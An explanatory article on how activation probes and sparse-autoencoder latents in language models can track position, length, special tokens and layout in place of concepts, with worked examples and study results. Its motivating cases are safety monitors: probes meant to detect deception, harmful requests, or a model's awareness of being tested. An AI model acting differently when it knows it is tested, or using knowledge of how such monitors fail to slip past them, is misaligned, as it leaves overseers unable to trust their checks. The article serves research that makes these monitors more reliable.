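# Position, length and formatting artifacts in language-model probes and features

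## How a probe can read the format of a text and seem to read a concept

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its next word from them. Researchers call these numbers activations and often study them with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a label such as "deceptive" or "harmful". Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations while answering. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini, its commercial model, to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Safety researchers also hope that probes could detect what a model's text conceals, such as an intention to deceive or an awareness of being tested.

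Besides the labeled concept, activations reflect a token's position, the length of the text, the markers around it and whether it is laid out as a list of options. If any of these correlates with the label in the training data, a probe can score well by detecting it instead of the concept, and the score alone is not enough to tell which one the probe detected.

### From tokens to activations

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 coordinates. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, 32 in that model. In each layer, attention heads first move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, takes the weighted average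 of their vectors, and adds a transformed version of that average to the token's own vector. A feed-forward network then computes something from each token's vector separately and adds the result to that vector.

Nothing in this process overwrites the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and they stress that it is simply a sum:

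activation of a token at layer L = its starting vector + everything that attention and feed-forward networks have added up to layer L

One activation holds many facts at once, superimposed, and each fact stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Attention runs only backwards in these models, so the last token's activation can hold a summary of the whole text, including its layout and length. Tokens with no meaning of their own get activations too. Models reserve special tokens to mark structure, such as the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that opens a text. Chat models wrap every message in a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special tokens and role names.

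### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe, a researcher collects texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, runs the model over all of them without changing its weights, and saves the activations at some layer. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this for concepts such as ambition and envy, with 70% of the texts for training, 10% for tuning and 20% held back for the final test. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation *h* by a weight and adds up the results:

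score = w·h + b

The list of weights *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and *b* is a constant. Logistic regression adjusts *w* repeatedly until the scores predict the labels as well as they can, usually with a penalty on large weights. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the negative texts from that of the positive texts and uses the difference as *w*. The Fisher discriminant, which Sadeghi and Becker (2026) describe in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, is an intermediate method. It starts from the same difference but gives less weight to directions along which texts of the same class vary a lot.

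The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three positives score 5, 4 and 1, and two negatives score 3 and 0. The positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the probe ranks negatives above positives more often than the reverse. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it suits comparisons between probes that score on different scales, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) note in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

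A text of a hundred tokens produces a hundred activations per layer but has only one label, so a probe needs a pooling rule to reduce the many activations to one. Last-token pooling keeps only the final activation. Mean pooling averages over all tokens, which weakens a signal present in only a few of them. Max pooling takes the highest value found at any token, which preserves such a signal but also lets a single outlier decide the result. Attention pooling learns from the training data how much weight to give each token. No rule is best in every case. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), last-token pooling worked best for detecting environmental content and max pooling for social and governance content.

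The pooling rule determines which parts of the format can reach the probe. If the rule selects only the last token and that token is a special token, the probe reads the activation of a structural marker. If the rule averages over all tokens, the average includes the template. Bajwa and Poesio found that template tokens made up 53% of a training example in one of their datasets, and removed them because they diluted the signal.

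Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, needs no labels. It is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where nearly all the *f* values are zero for any one token. Researchers call each learned direction a latent. They name the latents afterwards, typically by having a language model read the texts on which a latent is active and propose a description, so the name is a guess about what those texts share. The same sum also splits a probe's score into one term per latent, w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) use this to list the latents on which a probe depends.

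### What counts as a formatting artifact

A formatting artifact is a probe or feature signal that comes from position, length, special tokens or layout rather than from the concept the probe or feature is named after.

In a semantic confound, the unintended property that a probe reads is itself a concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes to tell from restaurant reviews whether the customer liked the service, using data in which opinions of the food mostly agreed with opinions of the service. The probes on one model that statistically tied for the best AUROC partly tracked opinions of the food. Rewriting a review to change only its verdict on the food moved their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two classes.

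A probe overfits when it fits accidents of its training examples. With thousands of coordinates and perhaps a few hundred texts, some direction will separate the classes by chance, a risk that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes to the high dimension of activations. Testing the probe on new texts from the same source reveals overfitting, because a chance separation does not carry over to them. This test doesn't reveal a formatting artifact, because the new texts have the same format.

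A multiple-choice layout is formatting, but it is also real evidence that a text is a test, because exam writers often supply four lettered options and people chatting with an assistant seldom do. Whether a probe's reliance on layout is an artifact therefore depends on what its makers claim it detects. If they claim that it detects prompts resembling a benchmark, the layout is part of what it should measure. The stronger claim, which is usually the one that matters for safety, is that the probe detects a model's recognition of being tested, even when the test looks like ordinary work. A score that disappears when the lettered options are removed does not support that claim.

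### The algebra of a class difference

Suppose that an activation is the sum of a concept part, a layout part and noise, the model that Klein uses in a simulation:

h = t·u + n·v + noise

Here *t* is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if not, *n* is 1 if it has the layout and 0 if not, and *u* and *v* are the directions in which the two show up. Average *h* over the positive texts, subtract the average over the negative texts, and the noise cancels:

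difference of means = u + (p₁ − p₀)·v

where p₁ is the share of positive texts with the layout and p₀ the share of negative texts with it. When the layout is equally common in both classes, the second term vanishes. When 95% of positives and 5% of negatives have it, the difference is u + 0.9v, and a probe built from it responds to layout as well as concept. How strongly depends on the lengths of the two vectors. If they stand at right angles and *v* is three times as long as *u*, changing the layout of a text moves the score 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 times as far as changing the concept.

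A trained probe does somewhat better than plain subtraction. In this setup one text in twenty breaks the pattern, so layout varies a little inside each class, and the Fisher discriminant marks it down for that. With noise of variance σ² in every direction, the discriminant is proportional to

u/σ² + 0.9·v/(σ² + 0.0475·|v|²)

where 0.0475 is 0.95 × 0.05, the variance of *n* within a class. Keep *v* three times as long as *u*. If the concept is faint, with noise as large as *u* itself, the layout still moves the score 5.7 times as far as the concept does. If the noise is a tenth of that size, the ratio drops to about 0.19. This is the sense in which a linear probe takes whichever property separates the classes more cheaply: it favours a large gap between the classes with little scatter around it, and a vivid layout beats a faint concept.

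A linear probe can use a property that merely correlates with a concept, even when the concept's own coordinates are enough to classify every training text correctly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for probes trained to maximize the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. If the correlated property also separates the texts closest to the boundary, the probe gives it some weight because doing so moves those texts farther away. This widens the margin without improving training accuracy.

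Balancing the training data removes the (p₁ − p₀) term, but it does not help if *u* and *v* point partly the same way. In Klein's simulation with balanced data, a change in the nuisance moved the score more as the two directions overlapped more, while the AUROC of the standard probes changed by at most 0.03.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher collects 1,000 prompts from tests and 1,000 from deployment (ordinary use), then trains a probe to detect whether the model is being tested. Multiple-choice questions make up 95% of the test prompts and 5% of the deployment prompts. If the probe responds only to layout, it will label every multiple-choice prompt "test" and every other prompt "deployment".

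| Dataset | Prompts | Multiple choice | Plain text | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 1,000 test | 950 | 50 | 950 |
| As collected | 1,000 deployment | 50 | 950 | 950 |
| Crossed | 1,000 test | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Crossed | 1,000 deployment | 500 | 500 | 500 |

On the data as collected, the probe is right on 1,900 of 2,000 examples (95%), and its AUROC is also 0.95. In the crossed design in the lower half of the table, where layout and label vary independently, its accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance level. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed real prompts in a similar way and found probes that followed the layout.

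The standard precaution, testing the probe on held-out data, does not reveal this problem. A random fifth of the collection contains about 200 test prompts, 190 of them multiple choice, and 200 deployment prompts, 10 of them multiple choice, so the probe scores 95% again. A random split preserves the regularities of the source, including the link between format and label. More prompts from the same source would only make the 95% estimate more precise.

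A probe with a perfect AUROC can still respond to format. Klein compares a score equal to *t* with a score equal to *t* + α*n*, where α is between 0 and 1. On the second score, every positive gets at least 1 and every negative gets at most α, so both scores have an AUROC of exactly 1, but only the second changes with the layout. Trained probes can also have the same AUROC but differ in how much they respond to a confound. Klein trained probes to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies, with gender and occupation strongly correlated in the training data. Dozens of probes tied for the best AUROC, around 0.998, but swapping the gender of the person described moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the distance between surgeon and nurse, depending on the probe.

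The composition of the training set affected the probes more than the natural association between two properties did. First-person wording has almost nothing to do with sentiment in ordinary product reviews, but when Klein sampled the reviews so that the two were correlated, the sentiment probes came to depend on the wording. Balancing the samples mostly removed that dependence. A probe can therefore come to depend on any quirk of how its dataset was assembled, including formatting, but training on a different dataset can often remove the dependence.

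*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures how much a probe direction depends on the wording of the prompt. Noël built difference-of-means directions from identical task texts wrapped in different wordings, some announcing an evaluation and some suggesting ordinary use. Two directions built with the same wordings from separate halves of the texts had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. With different wordings, the cosine fell to 0.37. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings. A researcher who used one pair of wordings and checked the direction on held-out texts would have found it almost perfectly stable.

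Other common checks also have limits. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels breaks the link between layout and label along with every other pattern in the labels, so it can't show whether the original probe read the format or the concept. A surface baseline, which is a classifier given only the text or simple counts, can show that format alone would be enough to predict the labels, but not that the probe relies on it.

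### Decoding a property does not show that the model uses it

Even if a probe passes the crossed test and does track the concept, it may reveal little about why the model behaves as it does. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this among the main limits of the method. The probe is a separate classifier, so it can succeed by finding information in the activations that the model never uses.

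Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can recover information that a network doesn't need for its task. They used an older kind of network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and trained some networks only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with roughly 80% accuracy, about as well as from networks trained on mixed sentences. Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors. Similarly, a language model's activations can contain layout and position even if the model doesn't use them, and a probe can rely on them.

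To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), one probe direction scored 0.632, well above a shuffled baseline, but removing it did not change the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker added directions to the activations to push models toward truthful answers or positive sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that pushed best were closer to the plain difference of means than the directions that detected the concept best were.

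Tiwari and colleagues studied a single truth probe. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the latents that the probe weighted most and the latents to which the model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive. Only about 12% of the top latents were on both lists. Removing shared latents flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing 16 latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for randomly chosen latents, but changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing shared latents did.

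## Attention sinks and the oversized first token

In most language models, later tokens give the first token of a text a large share of their attention, whatever word it is. Through the middle layers, a few coordinates of its activation are also hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. Researchers call a token that draws attention regardless of its meaning an attention sink, and the extreme values massive activations. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) count a value as massive if its size is above 100 and also more than 1,000 times the median in its layer.

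The discovery came in stages. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate similarity scores between word vectors. Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink in 2023, after finding that a model reading a long stream of text broke down once its memory dropped the first few tokens. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues tied the sinks to massive activations. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement from a 15-billion-parameter model, where 46.7% of all attention went to the first token, and 83% in one layer.

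### Why attention gathers there

An attention head computes two short vectors from each token's activation, a query and a key. The score s_ij between token *i* and an earlier token *j* is the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key, divided by the square root of their length. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_ii)]

The attention weights of token *i* are all positive and sum to one, so a head must distribute the full weight even when no earlier token is relevant to it. A modest lead in score is enough for one token to get most of that weight. If 99 tokens have the same score and one scores 6 points higher, that token gets 80% of the weight.

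The first token can attend only to itself, so for *i* = 1 the sum has a single term and a_11 = 1 in every head. Attention therefore adds a fixed linear function of the first token's own activation to that token. If a model starts every text with the same BOS token, the first token's activation at each layer is the same for every text.

An early feed-forward network then inflates it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how this happens in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. For the few coordinates affected, the network's output is roughly

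output ≈ λ(s·h)²

where *h* is the token's activation after rescaling, *s* is a fixed direction and λ is a very large coefficient. Because the dot product is squared, a token that lies along *s* gets an enormous value and a token at right angles to *s* gets almost nothing. The affected coordinates share nearly the same *s*, so they spike together and in fixed proportions. The linear function that attention applies to the first token turns it toward *s*. When Sun and colleagues tried the whole vocabulary at the first position of seven models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced massive activations. The same items rarely did so further along.

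Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the large values persist. Later blocks add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, until one or a few blocks near the end add almost the same values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which alternates 32 attention blocks with 32 feed-forward blocks, the fourth block adds the values and the 62nd removes them.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found a similarly sudden onset in ten models. It came at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, has no BOS token, so the first token was an ordinary piece of the input. They gave it commonsense questions, mathematics, logic problems and open-ended text, from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000, and the growth began at layer 7 every time. From that layer on, the first token's activation had nearly the same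 length and direction whatever the input. When they removed that layer's feed-forward network, the large values appeared for a while and then faded. When they removed the rescaling step before the network, the large values persisted but were much smaller.

A large activation can attract attention indirectly, through normalization, which rescales each activation to a standard length before it enters an attention block. When a few huge coordinates account for nearly all of an activation's length, rescaling shrinks the other coordinates almost to zero, so every inflated token ends up with nearly the same vector. The keys of these tokens are then nearly identical too, and training can align a head's queries with them. Sun and colleagues observed this alignment in a head with a sink but not in a head without one.

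Periods and line breaks can become sinks in the same way. Sun and colleagues found that, in the early layers, these delimiters attend mostly to themselves whatever comes before them. This makes them nearly equivalent to a first token, and the same feed-forward network inflates their activations. Other tokens can also become sinks. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) describes a model that transcribes speech from sound and video. In one example, tokens 20 and 21 were sinks along with the BOS token, and the activations of all three pointed in nearly the same direction. Rotating an ordinary token's activation produced a new sink, with massive activations, at position 10.

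### Large values without sinks, and sinks without large values

Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks are a downstream effect of massive activations. Sun and colleagues tested the connection more directly by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changing one design choice at a time. The table gives some of their results. The sink ratio is roughly the share of attention heads that concentrate on the first token. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower perplexity is better.

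| Change to the model or its training | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard design) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

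With extra normalization, the massive activations shrank by a factor of seven while the sinks stayed. When the model was trained only on predictions far into a text, most of the sinks disappeared and the activations grew tenfold. Each phenomenon can therefore occur when the other is much weaker. Predictions were about equally good throughout. The gate lets a head reduce its own output, so the head no longer needs somewhere to put unused attention. Sun and colleagues interpret the last row as a sign that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words.

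Timing within a single model also counts against a simple causal chain. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, recorded the layer at which at least half of the heads first gave the opening token more than 30% of their attention. In Qwen3 this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40. The sudden jump in activation size came at layer 6 in both groups, so the sink formed before the jump in the 10 early prompts.

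OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), the oldest model in these studies, has yet another mechanism. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's starting vector. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) tested the 124-million-parameter version on 300 inputs of exactly 40 tokens, split equally among ordinary language, mathematics and code, and measured how much attention tokens in the second half gave to the first position. The baseline was 0.563. Zeroing the first token's own starting vector left it at 0.561, so the effect did not depend on the word. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's cut it to 0.017.

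In GPT-2, the first feed-forward network turns the first position vector into massive activations at coordinates 138, 378 and 447. Each head also adds a constant vector to all its queries, and that constant matches the key these coordinates produce, so every later token gives the first position a higher attention score. Removing the constant lowered attention on the first position to 0.251. Many newer models have no such constant, and some have no position vectors, but they still form sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that training produces sinks through whatever mechanism the architecture allows, and that a remedy designed for one model may fail on another.

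For someone building a probe, an attention map is therefore a poor guide to the size of the activations, which is what distorts averages. A model can have strong sinks and activations of ordinary size, or weak sinks and enormous activations.

### Averages, differences and similarities

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the first token has a component of 2,000 along some direction *m* and all other tokens have none. Averaging over the *T* tokens of a text gives a component of 2,000/*T*:

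| Tokens in the text | Component of the average along *m* |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100 |
| 50 | 40 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 200 | 10 |

The average therefore encodes the length of the text. A linear probe can read the length from this one direction, even if no single token's activation contains it. Activations also encode length in other ways, which a later section covers.

A difference of means inherits the problem. In place of the earlier (p₁ − p₀)·*v*, the unwanted term is

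2,000 × (average of 1/*T* over positives − average of 1/*T* over negatives)

along *m*. If every positive text has 20 tokens and every negative text has 200, the term is 90. Let the concept itself contribute a difference of length 5 at right angles to *m*. A probe built from the total difference then responds to a change of length from 200 tokens to 20 with a shift of 90 × 90 = 8,100, and to a change of concept with a shift of 5 × 5 = 25.

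Matching the average length of the two classes doesn't fix this, because the term depends on the average of 1/*T*. Suppose all positives have 110 tokens, while half the negatives have 20 and half have 200. Both classes average 110 tokens, but the positives have a component of about 18 along *m* and the negatives 55. The term vanishes if both classes have the same distribution of lengths.

Some difference-of-means vectors are computed without averaging over tokens. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which computes a separate vector for each layer and token position. A vector computed at the last position excludes the first token's activation, although a final period or line break could itself be a sink. Max pooling has a different problem. If a probe's weights have even a small positive component along *m*, say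 0.01, the first token scores about 20 in every text. When no other token scores that high, every text gets the same result.

Similarity scores fail even when no probe is used. Suppose two unrelated 20-token texts have averages that, apart from *m*, have length 10 and are at right angles to each other and to *m*. Their cosine similarity should be 0, but if *m* adds a shared component of length 100 to each average, it is 0.99. For two 200-token texts with the same content parts, the shared component is 10 and the similarity is 0.5. Short texts would therefore look more alike than long ones, even when their content is unrelated.

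Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. If one token in 100 has the value 2,000 along the direction *m* and the rest have zero, the variance along *m* is 2,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 39,600. If the variance in all other directions totals 400, the first component is *m*, and it accounts for 99% of the total. Similarly, in the middle layers of ten real models, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

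The dominant direction also distorts the scores researchers use to judge sparse autoencoders. One autoencoder that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The direction also distorts the usual ranking of latents by how much removing them hurts the model. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents in this ranking had no counterpart when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. Many of these latents were fragments of the dominant direction, which each training run divided differently.

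Trained classifiers can be less vulnerable because they can learn to put little weight on *m* when it does not help. Delisle and Tan fitted logistic probes to averaged latents on four tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news stories. Removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. This is reassuring only for tasks where length has little to do with the label.

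### Whether sinks hold information

One view is that attention sinks are inert. The vector a head passes on from a sink token is usually very short, so a head that attends mostly to the sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Some researchers remove such heads to save computation.

Yoo and colleagues dispute this. They removed attention heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model for video, audio and text. Two heads gave the sink similar shares of their attention (76% and 78%), but removing the first raised the score on a test of audio-visual hallucinations by 1.36%, while removing the second lowered it by 3.91%. When they set the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero, attention to the sink fell sharply and accuracy on one video benchmark dropped from 65.8% to 61.3%. They think the sink adds nearly the same short vector to every token's output, and that this shared bias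 acts as a "global signal" that the rest of the network relies on.

In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) made the first token (BOS) informative by letting it attend to all the tokens after it, at one layer, while the model reads the prompt. Its activation could then be matched to the right input among 500 for up to 68% of inputs in one vision-language model and 97% in another, against 0.2% by chance. With the change, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 60.9% on four text benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the best rival method.

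This is good evidence that a model can use global information stored in the first token, but it does not show that ordinary models store any there. Zhu and colleagues also measured the unmodified BOS token and found it nearly the same for all inputs, as expected, since the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. The two sides of the dispute are partly answering different questions, because a constant can be essential to a model's computation, like the bias in a linear formula, without giving a probe any information about the text. A later sink, such as a period in the middle of a paragraph, can attend to what came before it, so its activation may hold some context in addition to the large values. Sinks on image patches, which a later section covers, can also hold global information.

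### Leaving the first token out

For a probe that averages over tokens, the simplest fix is to run the model as usual and leave the first token out of the average. If that token is always BOS, this loses no information, because its activation is the same for every text. Without a BOS token, it loses at most the information about which token came first.

Removing the first token from the model's computation can harm performance. When Shi and colleagues masked everything that Qwen3-4B's attention blocks read from that token, from the onset layer onwards, the average score on five benchmarks fell from 64.4% to 37.9%. Masking only a tenth of the coordinates, chosen by the model's own normalization weights, raised the score slightly, from 64.4% to 64.9%. Deleting the BOS token from the input doesn't eliminate the massive activations, because the next token then becomes the first, and nearly every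 item in the vocabulary produces them in that position.

Excluding the first token works better in some models than in others. Delisle and Tan recomputed the share of variance along the dominant direction without the first token. It fell from 96.7% to 3.9% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 92% to 88% in a Pythia model, and it remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In the last two models, other tokens also have massive activations. In the earlier illustration, if one line break in each text also has a component of 2,000, then without the first token the average over the remaining 19 tokens of a short text has a component of 105 along *m*, and the average over the remaining 199 tokens of a long one has 10, so the length signal is as strong as before. If the number of delimiters with massive activations varies between texts, the average also reflects punctuation and line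 breaks.

Filtering tokens by activation size covers these cases. Delisle and Tan discarded activations more than 5, 10 or 20 times as long as the median when they evaluated published autoencoders for Qwen models. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested. Before filtering, the error outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the reported error, and afterwards the two were almost equal. However, the filter can also discard delimiters that hold some context.

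Another option keeps every token but subtracts its component along the dominant direction *v*, replacing *h* with *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*. Delisle and Tan trained new autoencoders this way, adding the component back afterwards so that the model still received it. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For a probe, the subtraction also removes any part of the concept that lies along *v*. A milder option is to rescale every token's activation to the same length before averaging, which gives the first token the same 1/*T* share of the average as any other token but doesn't remove it.

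None of these steps undoes what attention has already copied from the sink into later tokens. There may be less to undo in newer models. Rizwan and colleagues report that in the 15-billion-parameter model, a gate on the attention output cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. They also report that production models now use such gates. The gate did not have that effect in their own models, which had only about a million parameters. A correction that one model needs may be unnecessary in another. Plotting the length of each token's activation vector against the token's position is a quick way to check.

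## Sparse-autoencoder features that track position or token identity

Activations of ordinary size also encode position, well beyond the first token. Some sparse-autoencoder features track how far a token is from the start of a text, paragraph or sentence. Many others respond to a specific token or short sequence of tokens. Either kind can be mislabeled as representing a concept.

### Latents that track position

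Most latents are active on very few tokens, but some are active on 10% to 50% of them. It was unclear whether these "dense" latents reflected something in the model or were a side effect of training the autoencoder. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens in Google's Gemma 2 2B, using published autoencoders with about 16,000 latents per layer.

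To find the position-tracking latents, they ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. At every token, they projected the activation *h* onto each dense latent's direction *d*, giving d·h. They used this projection instead of the latent's own value, which is zero below a learned threshold, because they suspected that the direction encodes position even when the value is zero. They then compared the projection with the distance from the last period, the last line break and the beginning of the input.

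They used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which measures how well the ranking of all tokens by distance agrees with their ranking by projection. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and near 0 if they are unrelated. They classified a latent as position-tracking if ρ was above 0.4 or below −0.4. This cutoff is lenient, since at 0.4 one ranking accounts for only 16% of the variance in the other, but the latents beyond it formed clear groups of outliers.

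| What the latent tracks | Distance measured from | Where it appears | Example in layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the input | Beginning of the input | All layers | Latent 697 |
| Position in the paragraph | Last line break | Mostly before layer 10 | Latent 8680 |
| Position in the sentence | Last period | Mostly before layer 10 | Latent 4341 |

They chart the number of latents of each kind in each layer but give no totals. Dense latents of all kinds are a small part of the dictionary. In the last layer, 21 latents of a different kind made up 20% of the dense ones, which implies about 105 dense latents in that layer. The middle layers have fewer.

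The sentence and paragraph groups overlap because periods and line breaks tend to occur together, so a latent that correlates with one usually correlates with the other. Latent 8680 does seem to track real paragraphs, since its pattern stayed the same when the researchers inserted extra line breaks that only changed the formatting. Distance from the last line break is therefore only a proxy for what this latent tracks.

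Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent both directions along one axis. For position, one latent in a pair would be active near the start of a text and the other later. Someone labeling them separately could give them unrelated names.

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for positional latents in another way, while testing a design in which each learned direction uses only a few of the activation's coordinates. The method relies on the entropy of the positions at which a latent is active. If p_i is the share of its activity at position *i*, the entropy is

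−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The inputs were 128 tokens long, so a latent's entropy over positions could range from 0 bits, if it was active at only one position, to 7 bits, if it was equally active at all of them. In the small model Pythia-70M, latent 2909 was active on many different tokens but at few positions, and Mendoza-Smith classified it as positional. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the same model had a nearly identical latent.

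Latent 2909 seems to be active at the beginning of the input, although Mendoza-Smith describes it as active at the beginnings of sentences. Sentences begin at many positions, so a sentence-start latent would have high entropy across positions. The latent's most frequent tokens include "package" and "#", which often open a file of code, and in all five sample texts the highlighted token belongs to the first word. Moving an opening sentence to the middle of a longer text would show which description is right, because a sentence-start latent would still respond to it.

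### Latents that track a token

Token identity takes up far more of some dictionaries than position does. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, examined a published set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common two-token sequences. (The two groups overlap.)

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute sparse-autoencoder latents that track short token sequences to the frequency of those sequences. Training minimizes the average error over all tokens, and in web text some short sequences are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one. A latent that reproduces the activation of a common sequence therefore reduces this error more than a latent for a rare idea. Nearby tokens also determine much of an activation. When Dooms and Wilhelm ran GPT-2 on only the last three tokens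 of a text, the activations were close to those for the whole text.

Their test is simple enough to use on any latent. They gave the model each token in the vocabulary on its own, after a BOS token, and recorded which latents responded. At layer 8, 76% of latents responded to at least one token. They then used these responses to predict which tokens would activate each latent. For the latents that had responded, they correctly predicted the top token in 39% of cases and at least one token in 66%. A minority of the layer's latents responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents seemed to have more interesting meanings.

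Dooms and Wilhelm also changed the autoencoder so that it has less reason to spend latents on tokens. They added a table with one stored vector per token:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + (stored vector for the current token)

With the table, fewer than 5% of latents responded to any single token. In a small blind comparison, the average complexity of the latents in one type of autoencoder rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The table also improved reconstruction in Pythia-1.4B, a larger model, so token identity isn't only a concern in GPT-2.

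A token latent becomes a formatting artifact when its token is a structural marker but the latent is named after a concept. Latent 2967 in Mendoza-Smith's dictionary is active mostly on periods and line breaks, and is labeled "end-of-sentence". Testing it on text full of decimal numbers would show whether it detects sentence endings or just those two characters. Latents that track pieces of ordinary words can be misnamed too. Latent 1834 is active on "doesn", "isn" and "don", the first pieces of contractions such as "doesn't". Someone who mainly saw it in a chat model's refusals could easily name it "refusal".

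### How a position gets the name of a concept

A person or language model naming a latent usually sees only the passages where the latent is most active. Mendoza-Smith showed two language models the top 15 passages for each latent, as windows of 16 tokens with the active token highlighted. From a window that short, a reader usually can't tell how far into the text the token is. The models could answer "no clear concept", but all 25 latents sampled from an ordinary autoencoder got a concept label.

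A label can also depend heavily on which passages the labeler sees. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain latent 7541 at layer 12 from five passages at a time. When all five came from the same text, its explanations were specific, including a band, a series of novels and childhood trauma. When they came from different texts, its explanations were vague, such as lists of related items. The researchers think this latent may mark whatever topic is current in a text. If so, the specific labels described the topics of the passages shown rather than the latent's general role.

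Shared layout can mislead a labeler in the same way. Suppose a latent tracks distance from the start of the input, with a value of 10 − p/20 at position *p* and a minimum of zero. A researcher collects 500 dangerous requests from a public list and 500 harmless ones from the logs of a chat service. All the requests are 12 tokens long, but each harmless one follows 150 tokens of standing instructions from the service. At the last token of the request, the latent's value is 9.4 for every dangerous request and 1.9 for every harmless one. The top 15 examples are all dangerous, so the obvious label is "requests for dangerous information". As a detector on this dataset, the latent has an AUROC of 1.

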